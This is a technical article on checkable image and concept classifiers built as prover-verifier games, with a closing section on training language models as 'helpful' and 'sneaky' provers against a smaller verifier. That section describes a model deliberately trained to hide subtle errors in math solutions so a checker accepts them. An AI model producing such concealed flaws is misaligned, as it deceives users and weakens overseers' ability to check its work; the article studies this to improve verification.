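Other results suggest that a larger pixel allowance would have helped a great deal. Hooker and colleagues' retrained network reached 63.5% accuracy on ImageNet photographs from a random tenth of the pixels. Turan and colleagues cite Variational Information Pursuit, a method that selects image patches one at a time, which reached about 60% on CIFAR-100 after seven patches of 8 by 8 pixels. They warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, but the result does show that pixel evidence can support much more than 15% accuracy when it comes in larger, connected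 pieces. The pixel version's completeness was about 97% on simple synthetic scenes, where it could show 9% of the picture.

The pixel version's Arthur also starts as an ordinary image network, ResNet-18, while the concept version relies on CLIP, which was trained on far more data. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from using concepts and how much comes from using CLIP. A fairer test would give the pixel version larger patches and an Arthur built on CLIP.

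Arthur's higher accuracy than ResNet-50 is also due to CLIP. Before the provers were added, Arthur used all 10,000 scores and reached 85.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 77.07% on ImageNet-1k, already higher than ResNet-50 on both. Making the decisions checkable then lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 10 points on ImageNet-1k.

The Neural Concept Verifier's advantage over the nonlinear bottleneck model on CIFAR-100 has a similar explanation. The bottleneck model used SpLiCE, which describes each picture with a few phrases from the same vocabulary and sets the scores for the rest to zero. Arthur, the verifier, started with the scores for all the phrases and was already almost seven points ahead before the game began. On ImageNet-1k, the linear bottleneck model also based its decisions on a short list of named concepts and was more accurate than the Neural Concept Verifier,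 though nobody tested it against misleading selections.

### How many concepts does Arthur need?

Turan and colleagues varied the number of concepts that Merlin could send and measured completeness on pictures outside the training set:

| Concepts per picture | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.32% | 55.96% |
| 8 | 71.20% | 60.98% |
| 16 | 81.82% | 64.60% |
| 32 | 83.32% | 67.04% |
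| 64 | 84.01% | 69.03% |

Soundness was above 99.8% throughout. Four scores out of 10,000 were enough to pick the right one of 1,000 classes more than half the time. But even with 64 concepts, completeness on ImageNet-1k was eight points below Arthur's accuracy before the game.

With eight concepts on CIFAR-100, results varied widely across ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. That is about what one would expect if nine runs reached 79% and one failed almost completely. On the training images, the standard deviation was only 2.6 points, so a developer who looked only at training results could have missed the problem.

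A person reading the certificates would prefer four concepts to 32. Turan and colleagues illustrate their ImageNet certificates by listing the five concepts that Merlin selected most often for a class. This list is easier to read than the certificates Arthur receives. They compare the two kinds of certificate by example and don't test whether people can use either kind to catch a mistake.

### What happens without Morgana

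To measure Morgana's contribution, the researchers trained Arthur with γ = 0, so that her evidence had no effect on his training. Completeness remained high, but soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet-1k. Once they gave her loss some weight, soundness recovered to nearly the values in the main results, and completeness hardly changed.

The paper's strongest experimental result is that an Arthur trained only with Merlin looks just as good in ordinary use, yet Morgana could lead him to a wrong answer on nine out of ten ImageNet pictures. This also shows that Morgana can find misleading evidence when Arthur has no defence against her, but not how well she can find the rarer weaknesses of an Arthur who has trained against her.

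### Is Arthur sound, or is Morgana weak?

On ImageNet-1k, Morgana led the fully trained Arthur to a wrong answer on 0.06% of pictures. As with any measured soundness, this figure applies only to the Morgana used to measure it. There are about 10⁹² ways to select 32 concepts from 10,000, which is too many to check them all.

Earlier experiments give a reason to suspect that Morgana, played by a network in the Neural Concept Verifier, was too weak. Wäldchen and colleagues found that once Arthur was hard to fool, a network playing Morgana became difficult to train and diverged. If Arthur later developed a weakness, the network adapted slowly, whereas an optimiser that searched each image separately could find it at once.

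Merlin's failures provide a check on how strong the trained Morgana was. On ImageNet-1k, Arthur failed to name the right class from Merlin's evidence for 33% of pictures, either abstaining or naming a wrong class. Whenever he named a wrong class, Merlin's selection was itself a misleading certificate that a perfect Morgana could have sent. If only a tenth of the failures were wrong answers, a Morgana who copied Merlin would mislead Arthur on 3.3% of pictures, about 55 times as often as the trained Morgana did.

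Turan and colleagues don't report how many of these failures were abstentions. Some were probably wrong answers, because Merlin's part of the loss doesn't reward Arthur for abstaining. If many were, Arthur may have learned to recognise Morgana's style of selection instead of testing the evidence. Anil and colleagues designed their frozen-verifier test to expose this kind of failure.

Such a test would take little compute here because Arthur is a small network. An auditor could build a misleading certificate one concept at a time, trying all 10,000 concepts at each step and keeping the one that most favours a wrong class. This takes about 320,000 runs of Arthur per picture, which a modern graphics processor could probably do in seconds. The search might miss some misleading certificates, but each one it found would lower the measured soundness.

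### What the theorem guarantees for one class in a thousand

Turan and colleagues don't calculate the bound on precision, which compares each class with all the others combined. Calculating it for ImageNet-1k gives no guarantee for a typical class.

Because a class such as "candle" contains only one picture in 1,000, there is very little uncertainty about whether a picture belongs to it:

H = −0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits.

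The guaranteed information, H − H_b(precision), is positive only if the guaranteed precision exceeds 0.999. But the bound on precision is at most 1 − e_c, where e_c is Merlin's error rate on the worse of the two classes. For a class with average completeness, e_c is 0.33, so the bound can't exceed 0.67, even with perfect soundness. An empty certificate would do better, since someone who assumes that no picture shows a candle is right 99.9% of the time.

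Any guarantee would require Merlin to fail on fewer than one in 1,000 pictures of the class. The usual ImageNet validation set contains only 50 pictures per class, too few to establish such a low rate. The problem is milder on CIFAR-100, where each class carries 0.081 bits and needs a precision above 0.99, but average completeness limits the bound to 0.83.

The formula is severe partly because it applies the error rate of the worse class to the whole dataset. If that class contains one picture in 1,000, a 33% error rate on it affects only 0.033% of all pictures. A version that weighted each class by its size would be much less severe, but it would still need a limit on κ.

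### How large can κ be for sets of concepts?

Turan and colleagues claim that κ is at most the number of active concepts per input. If that were true, κ would be at most 32 here, and at most 12 in the version for synthetic scenes, where Merlin selects 12 of 64 entries.

The lemma cited for this claim doesn't support it. The lemma limits κ to the number of possible certificates in an input, where each certificate is a whole set of concepts with their scores. There are about 3.3 trillion ways to choose 12 entries out of 64. The smaller limit would apply only if Merlin sent one concept at a time.

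A small example shows that the claim itself is false, at least if concepts are either present or absent. Suppose that every picture has four active concepts and that Merlin sends two of them. One island picture has a sail, a rope, a wave and a gull, which form six pairs. Each of six boat pictures contains a different one of these pairs, along with two unrelated concepts. No other island picture contains any of the pairs. Each pair therefore occurs in all of the island pictures that contain any of the six, but in only one sixth of the boat pictures that do. So κ is at least 6, which is more than both the number of active concepts and the number that Merlin sends.

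The true κ for photographs may be small, since 3.3 trillion is only an upper limit. But nobody has measured it, and moving from pixels to concepts doesn't ensure that it is small, contrary to what the paper suggests.

Precision is no easier to measure with CLIP scores, because they are continuous and two photographs will almost never agree exactly on 32 of them. In a finite dataset, nearly every certificate therefore occurs in just one picture and has a precision of 100%, whether or not it is good evidence. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that precision for such encodings is meaningful only over the whole population of possible pictures.

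### Trust moves to the encoder

With pixel certificates, the pixels Arthur doesn't receive can affect his answer only by influencing which pixels Merlin selects. But each concept score depends on the whole picture, so any part of it can affect all 32 scores. Arthur's decision still depends only on the selected scores, but a user has to trust that CLIP's scores measure what their names suggest.

An auditor who has the photograph can rerun CLIP and confirm the scores, or ask for a cryptographic proof that a committed encoder produced them. Either check would rule out invented scores, but wouldn't establish that a high score for "rodeo" means the picture has anything to do with a rodeo. The measured soundness doesn't cover this, because Morgana may only select scores. The game excludes attackers who alter the photograph to change its scores.

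The names also raise a question about what counts as evidence. The vocabulary contains many of the class names, which the researchers deliberately didn't remove. These are the five concepts that Merlin selected most often in 32 pictures of each class:

| Class | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Candle | candle, candles, advent, yen, cover |
| Crate | shipment, logistics, crate, wood, cardboard |
| Cowboy hat | fedora, cowgirl, rodeo, southwestern, boots |
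| Slot machine | slots, bet, customizable, odds, bingo |

Turan and colleagues reply that Arthur doesn't receive the label, and that Merlin still has to find an informative set among 10,000 scores. This is a fair defence of the accuracy figures but a less convincing one of the certificate, because a high score for "candle" mainly shows a user that CLIP reached the same conclusion. The list for "cowboy hat" gives the user more to check against the picture. The researchers chose these classes as clear examples and say that the concepts are less interpretable for some other classes.

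*Leakage* might explain why a concept as unrelated as "yen" is used to label something a candle. Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information about the class that is unrelated to the concept's name. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), the score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, and the model uses that score to predict "male". Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so it is easy to overlook.

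Even a phrase that has nothing to do with a picture gets a CLIP score above zero, and small differences in that score may help identify the picture's class. For a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100, *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of scores lie between 0.11 and 0.19. Merlin could even select "boots" because its score is unusually low, and a reader who saw only the word would wrongly conclude that the picture shows boots.

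A classifier can beat chance even when its concepts are meaningless. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) trained a linear model on random "concepts". With the most important 10% of them removed, the model still classified about 20% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 1% for guessing. So high completeness doesn't show that the concepts' names are accurate.

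Morgana can't prevent leakage. She can defeat a code in which Merlin selects uninformative concepts, but a leaked score carries information about the class, so Arthur is right to use it. The fault is in the score's name, which affects neither completeness nor soundness. Replacing all 10,000 phrases with numbers would leave both rates unchanged.

### Would yes-or-no concepts help?

One remedy is to round each score to "present" or "absent". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the true concepts carry no information about the class. A model with continuous concept scores still reached high accuracy, which must have come from leakage. With rounded scores, its accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of chance.

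The hard masks in the Neural Concept Verifier make the selection yes-or-no but leave the selected scores continuous. Rounding the scores as well would give a reader claims she could check, such as "this picture contains a rope". It would also allow the same certificate to occur in several pictures, so researchers could begin to measure precision. But it would probably lower completeness, and someone would have to choose a threshold for each of 10,000 phrases.

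Measuring leakage is another option, but a low figure doesn't always mean that a model predicts from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four types of concept bottleneck model, using a single training run for each. One had almost no leakage, but only because it predicted the class from the image and not from its concepts. The 2026 work on overhead images tests for leakage more directly, by adding irrelevant concepts that contain hidden information from relevant ones and counting how often a model selects them. An auditor could run the same test on Merlin.

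### Has anyone repeated the results?

Turan and colleagues presented a first version of the system at a workshop in 2025 and published the full paper at ICML in 2026. No independent replication or stronger attack on its verifier seems to have appeared yet. The code and data are public, and the CIFAR-100 version trains in about 20 minutes once the encodings exist, so computing time is not much of an obstacle to attempting either.

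A replication could begin by counting how many of Merlin's failures are wrong answers, which requires no new training. It could then attack the frozen Arthur with a search on each picture, and retrain the system after removing class names and their synonyms from the vocabulary. If completeness on ImageNet-1k stayed near 67% after retraining, the certificates would be much better evidence than a score for "candle". A sharp drop would mean that CLIP had been doing most of the classification and Arthur had largely been repeating its answer.

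## Does checkability hold up when the classes follow complex logical rules?

The Neural Concept Verifier reduces a photograph to 32 concept scores. These may not be enough to determine its class, because how much evidence a decision needs depends on the rule that defines the class, and some rules require the whole input.

### How long must a certificate be?

Suppose an input has n bits and a certificate reveals some of them to a verifier. The table shows how many bits the certificate must reveal so that the hidden ones cannot change the answer.

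| Rule | Bits needed to prove "yes" | Bits needed to prove "no" |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of n bits is 1 | 1 | n |
| At least three of five bits are 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Exactly one of n bits is 1 | n | 2 if several bits are 1, n if none is |
| An odd number of n bits are 1 (parity) | n | n |

A single 1 proves "at least one", but to prove there are no 1s the prover has to reveal every bit, because any hidden bit could be a 1. For "at least three of five", three 0s are enough for a "no", since only two bits remain. "Exactly one" needs all n bits for a "yes" because the verifier must also confirm that the others are 0. Parity always needs all n bits, because any hidden bit could change the answer. For example, if one bit is hidden and the others contain four 1s, the total is odd if the hidden bit is 1 and even if it is 0.

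The number of bits needed to check a decision has little to do with whether the rule is linear. "At least one" is linear and can need all n bits, while the XOR of two particular bits is nonlinear and needs only those two, however large n is. Turan and colleagues give "three out of five symptoms" as an example of a nonlinear relationship. If that means at least three, a linear classifier can compute it by counting the symptoms and checking whether the count exceeds 2.5.

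These lengths apply only to certificates made of the input's own bits. With the sumcheck protocol, a prover could convince a verifier of the sum of many committed bits, and therefore of their parity, without sending every bit. But a person couldn't read that exchange as a reason for the answer.

A certificate can be too short even when the error rates are good. Suppose Arthur must determine the parity of three uniformly random bits, and the provers reveal two. He answers "odd" to two 0s, "even" to two 1s, and "don't know" to one of each. From 100, Merlin reveals the two 0s and Arthur correctly answers "odd". From 011, Merlin reveals the two 1s and Arthur correctly answers "even". Merlin can get the correct answer this way on every input that contains both digits, and the worst Morgana can get on those inputs is "don't know". Arthur is wrong only on 000 and 111, so completeness and soundness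 are both 75%. But each certificate occurs in one odd and one even input, so its precision is 50%, the same as guessing.

As with the pictures of fish and fruit, the code works because it fails on few inputs. These failures become rarer as the inputs get longer. With seven bits, of which the provers reveal six, a similar scheme based on an error-correcting code brings both rates to 87.5%, and with 1,023 bits both exceed 99.9%, while precision stays at 50% throughout.

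### Which features settle a network's answer?

The necessary certificate length for a trained classifier has to be computed, and Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard that is. They call an input a *completion* of a set of revealed features if it agrees with all of them. The set is a sufficient reason if the classifier gives every completion the same answer. In their example, a journal's software rejects any paper that has more than ten pages and a font size below 11 points, so those two features are a sufficient reason for rejection.

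A sufficient reason guarantees the classifier's answer, not the true class, so wrong answers have sufficient reasons too. The guarantee holds for every possible way of filling in the remaining features, including combinations that never occur in practice, whereas precision counts only inputs from the actual population.

| Type of classifier with yes-or-no features | Checking one sufficient reason | Deciding whether one of a given size exists |
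|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Decision diagram (a generalisation of a decision tree) | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For a linear classifier, a program can set each hidden feature to its most damaging value and compute the score once. To find a smallest sufficient reason, it keeps the features whose worst values would damage the score the most. In a network, the most damaging value of one feature depends on the others, so neither method works.

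In *coNP* problems, a "no" answer has a short certificate. If a set of features isn't sufficient, a single completion that changes the classifier's decision proves it, but a "yes" has no such proof in general. To find a small sufficient reason, a program has to pick a set of features and then check that no completion changes the decision. Problems with this structure belong to the class *Σ₂ᵖ*, which most computer scientists believe is larger than NP.

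An auditor might accept a set of revealed entries that fixes the answer for, say, 95% of completions, but this makes the exact problem no easier. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a set of limited size exists is complete for NP^PP, a class that combines guessing a set with counting its completions. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) states the result for equally likely inputs and any required probability of at least one half and below 1. Barceló and colleagues show that even for a linear classifier, a program probably can't quickly compute the exact share of completions that give a particular answer, though it can quickly check whether the revealed entries settle that answer.

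An auditor can estimate the share by filling in the hidden features at random many times. This makes it practical to check a proposed set, within a margin of error, but not to find a small one. The 2019 complexity paper also proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. Returning all d features is already within a factor of d, so no fast method can guarantee a much better result in the worst case.

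Current tools give a weaker guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a standard procedure that starts with all features and tries to remove them one at a time. After each removal, a formal verifier checks whether the remaining features still guarantee the same answer, usually within a limited range around the input. The result is *subset-minimal*, meaning that no remaining feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes this from a sufficient reason with the fewest possible features.

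The difference can be large. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, and also anyone with a permanent job, no debts and a savings account. An applicant who meets all four conditions needs to show only the guarantor. If the procedure removes the guarantor first, it ends with the other three entries and can't remove any of them. The procedure also has to solve one verification problem per feature, which means 784 for one image of a handwritten digit.

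### Networks that supply their own reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, avoid this search by training a network to output a sufficient reason along with its answer. The network processes the whole input and returns a class and a score for every feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the reason. The network then processes the input again with the other features altered, and training minimises

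(prediction error) + λ × (disagreement between the two answers) + ξ × (size of the reason)

where λ and ξ are weights. In the main experiments, an attack altered the unselected pixels by up to 0.12 each to try to change the answer.

| Images | Pixels in the reason | Reasons that withstood the attack | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
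| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |

The network took about a ten-thousandth of a second to produce a reason for an ImageNet picture, while Anchors, an established post-hoc method, took about two minutes. Anchors' reasons withstood the attack more often than the network's, at 88.94%, but contained 20% of the pixels.

These reasons are much weaker than Merlin's certificates. Because the unselected pixels change by at most 0.12, the network still receives a slightly distorted version of the whole photograph. If the network withstood the attack with no pixels fixed, even an empty set would count as a sufficient reason. The attack can also miss a harmful change, so the percentages are upper estimates.

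In another experiment on digits, the researchers replaced the unselected pixels with random values. The reasons shrank to 0.65% of the image, about five pixels, and the network still repeated its answer 99.11% of the time. Five pixels seem too few to identify a digit so reliably. Since the same network chooses the pixels and classifies the result, it has probably learned a code like the ones Merlin and Arthur develop when they train without an opponent. An auditor could test this by adding a Morgana, who would try to produce a different answer by choosing five pixels from the same digit.

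### What does training a verifier on certificates avoid?

Arthur never receives the unselected features, so every certificate is by construction a sufficient reason for his answer, and nobody has to check the completions.

Finding a good certificate remains hard. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a smallest set of features that preserves a network's answer is NP-complete when fixed values replace the hidden features, like the zeros that Arthur receives for unselected concepts. This is easier than the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, because a single run of the network can test a proposed set, but no known algorithm is fast in every case. Merlin may therefore miss a good certificate, and Morgana may miss a misleading one.

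Training also can't shorten a certificate when the rule requires a long one. If Merlin may reveal only part of the input in a parity problem, Arthur has to abstain, guess or rely on a code.

### Do concepts need a nonlinear classifier?

Turan and colleagues begin with a toy example. Each picture contains one to four squares or circles, each coloured orange or blue. In the XOR task, a picture belongs to class one if it contains an orange square or a blue circle, but not both. In the counting task, it does if exactly one shape is blue. The classifiers received the correct form and colour of every shape.

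| Classifier | XOR | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.766 | 0.677 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 16 units | 0.953 | 0.982 |

The linear results are even weaker than they look. Always predicting the more common class would be right about 56% of the time on XOR and 59% on counting, if the number, form and colour of the shapes are evenly distributed.

A linear classifier could solve both tasks if it received concepts such as "exactly one blue shape". But the program that computes the concepts would then have to do the counting, and an auditor would have to trust that program. Turan and colleagues add that such concepts are harder to detect and interpret, and that each new task would need its own.

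They next test the full system, including its provers, on CLEVR-Hans3 and CLEVR-Hans7, two sets of computer-generated scenes with three and seven classes. Scenes in one class, for example, must contain a small cube and a small metal sphere. A separate network first divides each scene into objects and encodes their properties. Merlin then sends 12 entries from this encoding.

| Model | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
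|---|---|---|
| Neural Concept Verifier (completeness) | 98.92% | 97.89% |
| Nonlinear concept model | 98.13% | 97.83% |
| Linear concept model | 95.44% | 89.12% |
| Image network on the full picture (ResNet-18) | 97.87% | 98.71% |

Soundness against the trained Morgana was 100% on both sets. The comparison with the nonlinear concept model is fair here because that model's results match those of Arthur's own network before the provers were added. Making the decisions checkable did not reduce accuracy on these scenes. Completeness was still 97.69% and 96.71% when Merlin could send only four entries.

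Rules like the one about the cube and the sphere suit a prover because it can prove that a scene satisfies them by showing two objects. These rules resemble "at least one" more than parity, so we can't tell from the results how the system would handle a rule that needs long certificates.

### Logical rules on real photographs

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) introduced a harder test, COCOLogic, which sorts photographs of everyday scenes into ten classes, such as "Pair of Pets" and "Animal Meets Traffic". The class rules combine "and", "or", "not" and counts of objects, and every photograph satisfies exactly one rule.

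| Model | Accuracy or completeness |
|---|---|
| Neural Concept Verifier | 75.42% |
| Nonlinear concept model | 70.09% |
| Linear concept model | 58.84% |
| ResNet-50 | 65.80% |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier on pixels | 42.57% |

The gap of almost 17 points between the Neural Concept Verifier and the linear model has several causes. Replacing the linear classifier with a nonlinear one accounts for about 11 points. The rest may come from the encoding, as on CIFAR-100, because Arthur again started with more scores than the concept models did. He reached 81.39% before the provers joined, so the game lowered his result by six points. Better concepts can also greatly improve a linear model. When *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* added a program that finds individual objects, its linear model rose from 58.84% to 68.84%.

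The figures may measure different things. Elsewhere in their paper, Turan and colleagues describe the 75.42% as balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. The 58.84% matches a figure that *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* reports as ordinary accuracy.

Soundness was 97.87%, so Morgana misled Arthur on about 2% of photographs, compared with 0.06% on ImageNet. The rate may be higher here because Morgana can also mislead Arthur by hiding the object that breaks a rule with "not" or "exactly".

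### Photographs that almost satisfy the rule

A classifier can do well on COCOLogic without learning its rules. *COCOLogic-V2* (Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bowl alone predicts the class "Unlikely Breakfast Guests". Some of these researchers also worked on the first version of COCOLogic and on the Neural Concept Verifier.

Their new version has ten rules, and a photograph may satisfy several of them or none. For each rule, they also collect *near-boundary* photographs, which fail it by a single condition. For instance, "Double Serving" requires exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza, so its near-boundary photographs contain either one or all three. A classifier that has only learned to detect tableware will get these wrong.

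| Concepts | Classifier | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct object labels | Linear | 94.0% | 44.1% |
| Correct object labels | Nonlinear | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| Labels from an object detector | Nonlinear | 92.1% | 48.5% |
| CLIP scores | Linear | 84.7% | 28.1% |
| CLIP scores | Nonlinear | 86.5% | 27.1% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that logical rules need a nonlinear classifier, because both classifiers received the same correct labels. With CLIP scores, the nonlinear classifier had no advantage near the boundary, and both did worse than a coin toss. They usually output "yes" when a photograph contained roughly the right objects. Some near-boundary groups have as few as three test photographs, but small groups can't explain a gap as large as the one between 94% and 27%.

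Nobody has yet tested the Neural Concept Verifier on this version. It may well have the same weakness, because its Arthur also relies on CLIP scores, though for 10,000 phrases instead of object category names. The original COCOLogic couldn't fully reveal this weakness because every photograph in it satisfies one of the rules, so "none of them" is never the right answer.

On both versions, the difficulty is recognising the objects, not certificate length. Each new rule involves at most five kinds of object, so a few reliable concepts would be enough for most of the rules, and a few reliable counts for the others.

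### Can the game prevent shortcuts?

The CLEVR-Hans scenes were designed to test *shortcuts*, accidental features that predict the class in training but not afterwards. For example, grey cubes go with one particular class in the training data but not in the test data. Turan and colleagues trained three kinds of model on different shares of clean pictures, which lack the shortcut, and measured their accuracy on clean test pictures.

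| Clean pictures in training | Model | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Linear | 90.54% | 85.27% |
| None | Nonlinear | 95.04% | 90.69% |
| None | Neural Concept Verifier | 94.21% | 92.23% |
| 1% | Linear | 91.03% | 85.41% |
| 1% | Nonlinear | 94.84% | 92.65% |
| 1% | Neural Concept Verifier | 97.11% | 94.68% |
| 5% | Linear | 93.34% | 86.37% |
| 5% | Nonlinear | 96.13% | 95.19% |
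| 5% | Neural Concept Verifier | 98.88% | 96.24% |
| 20% | Linear | 93.46% | 87.21% |
| 20% | Nonlinear | 98.09% | 97.00% |
| 20% | Neural Concept Verifier | 98.82% | 97.74% |

Without clean pictures, the nonlinear concept model had higher test accuracy than the Neural Concept Verifier on CLEVR-Hans3, at 95.04% against 94.21%. This result, from the paper's table, contradicts the claim in the paper's text that the Neural Concept Verifier had the highest test accuracy in every setting. The nonlinear concept model's accuracy also fell less between pictures with the shortcut and pictures without it, by 3.66 points against 5.23.

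That result fits the theory. Grey cubes are informative in the training data, like the punctuation added to film reviews, so Morgana can't use them to mislead Arthur. A few clean pictures can change this, because they may contain grey cubes in the wrong class, which she can use. On CLEVR-Hans3, 105 clean pictures raised the Neural Concept Verifier's accuracy by almost three points but didn't improve the nonlinear model's.

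The result may not be entirely due to Morgana, since Turan and colleagues don't report the same test without Morgana. Merlin's short selections and Arthur's extra training might each help on their own. A developer who can collect a hundred clean pictures has good reason to try the method, but a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut probably won't know which pictures to collect.

### "Absent" or "not shown"?

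One rule in *COCOLogic-V2*, "Empty Seat", requires a chair or couch, and no person. Suppose each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and every concept the prover doesn't select is also set to 0. From a photograph of an empty chair, Merlin sends "chair" and "no person", so Arthur receives a 1 for the chair and zeros for everything else. From a photograph of someone sitting on a chair, Morgana sends only "chair", and Arthur receives the same numbers.

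Training can't solve this, because Arthur has to give the same answer in both cases. In general, he can't safely accept that a rule holds if an extra object could break it, which excludes "exactly one", parity and every rule with a "not". He also can't safely answer "no" to "at least one", even if the prover is willing to reveal every bit.

The CLIP scores in the Neural Concept Verifier partly avoid the problem. They are rarely exactly zero, so Arthur can in principle tell a low score from a hidden one. But rounding the scores to reduce leakage would bring the problem back in full.

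The experiments by Bassan and colleagues suggest that zeros are a poor choice for images too. When they replaced the unselected pixels of handwritten digits with zeros, which are black, the network needed 23.69% of the pixels and lost 1.26 points of accuracy. With random values, it needed 0.65% and lost no accuracy. They attribute the difference to how unusual the blacked-out images are. Another cause could be that revealing a black pixel doesn't change the image when every hidden pixel is already black.

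A simple remedy is to give Arthur a second number for each concept, 1 if the prover selected it and 0 if not. This would double the size of his input but let him require evidence that no person is present. Testing him on the near-boundary photographs could show whether he would learn to do so.

### Seeing the concepts but not the rule

Suppose Merlin sends "bottle", "cup" and "no pizza", and Arthur answers "Double Serving". A reader of the certificate can compare the three concepts with the photograph, but can't tell from them whether Arthur applied the rule "exactly two" or would have given the same answer to the bottle alone. Arthur's rule is spread over the weights of a nonlinear network, and the original classifier was hard to audit for the same reason.

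For short certificates, she could ask for a table of Arthur's answers to every combination of the concepts. Three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations and four have 16, which a person can read, but 32 concepts have more than four billion.

Another option is to replace Arthur with rules that people can read, which would also make some formal questions easier. For decision trees, Barceló and colleagues' results mean that a program can quickly check a sufficient reason, and *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the complexity of finding a probabilistic one drops from NP^PP to NP. But *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that checking whether one set of features determines the classifier's decision on *every* input is coNP-hard even for linear classifiers.

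Readable rules have had mixed accuracy in tests. Turan and colleagues compared their system with Deep Concept Reasoning, which learns logical rules over concepts. Deep Concept Reasoning reached 38.61% on COCOLogic and 51.76% on CIFAR-100, and was too slow to train on ImageNet. But they trained its image network from scratch, while their own system used CLIP. When Steinmann and colleagues gave Deep Concept Reasoning a pretrained network, it reached 82.3% balanced accuracy on the new version of COCOLogic, where guessing gives 50%. Near the boundary it scored 48.5%, much better than either classifier with CLIP scores but still no better than guessing.

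Steinmann and colleagues also tested a system that writes a short program for each rule from 24 example photographs. With correct object labels, it reached 89.2% balanced accuracy and 90.6% near the boundary. When the vision-language model Gemma 4 had to recognise the objects, the figures fell to 72.3% and 74.5%. These photographs were easier than most because the researchers had picked ones that showed the relevant objects clearly.

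A program of this kind could replace Arthur, with Merlin pointing out the objects it needs. Someone who read the rule "exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza" could then look for the pizza herself.

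## Does checkability carry over when the evidence is text?

A language model can write out a rule and the steps it takes to apply it, which pixels and concept scores can't convey. But a prover that writes text can also make things up. Arthur was protected from this because his provers could only select parts of the input.

Suppose Tom and Jerry want to paint rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers up to 400 square feet, and they share the cost equally. They need three gallons, so each pays $75. A language model that researchers had trained to mislead calculated 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounded up to four gallons, and concluded that each would pay $100. The other steps follow correctly, so a reader in a hurry might well accept the answer.

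*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, adapts the game of Anil and colleagues to written solutions. The verifier, a much smaller language model than the prover, receives the problem and a solution and classifies the solution as right or wrong. It stands in for a person, and the researchers hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be easier for people to check.

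### Helpful and sneaky provers

The problems were grade-school word problems with known answers, including 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated. Half went to the prover and half to the verifier. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family.

Training runs in rounds. First, a fresh copy of the verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones. For two solutions with scores V₁ and V₂, the probability it assigns to the first being the better one is

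1 / (1 + e^(−(V₁ − V₂))),

so a lead of two points means 88%. Then a fresh copy of the prover practises against this verifier in two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct and convincing solutions. In the sneaky role, its instructions are to hide a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Its solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round, and nothing else carries over.

The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the other solutions to the same problem:

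| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.8 above the average score | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, 0.8 above the average score | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Correct or wrong, below the average score | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore scores lower with a correct solution that the verifier rates poorly than with this wrong one that the verifier rates highly. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because penalising every solution that didn't fit its role worked less well. Under that penalty, the two roles developed different styles, which a verifier can learn to recognise instead of the errors. With the reward in the table, a very small classifier could still tell the two roles apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but it did little better than chance in the last round.

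### How much weaker can the verifier be?

The researchers varied the verifier's size, which they measured by the computing power used to pretrain it:

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and solutions degenerated into repetition |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The verifier became harder to fool from round to round |
| Equal | The prover was accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool |

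They suspect that the smallest verifier couldn't check the solutions, and that a prover the same size as its verifier could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily. Poor tuning might also explain both failures.

To measure soundness, they trained new provers that had only the sneaky role, using three different rewards. Against a verifier 1/100 the prover's size, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps in any round after the initial one. Against a verifier 1/1,000 the prover's size, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

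The flaws that the verifier missed became subtler on average, according to GPT-4's ratings of short portions of each solution. But the verifier gave a high score to a late-round solution about firewood in which November had 11 days, 28 − 11 equaled 14, and the final answer was 17 trees instead of 8. Most adults would notice these errors at once. A small language model and a person evidently miss different errors, so testing one can't replace testing the other.

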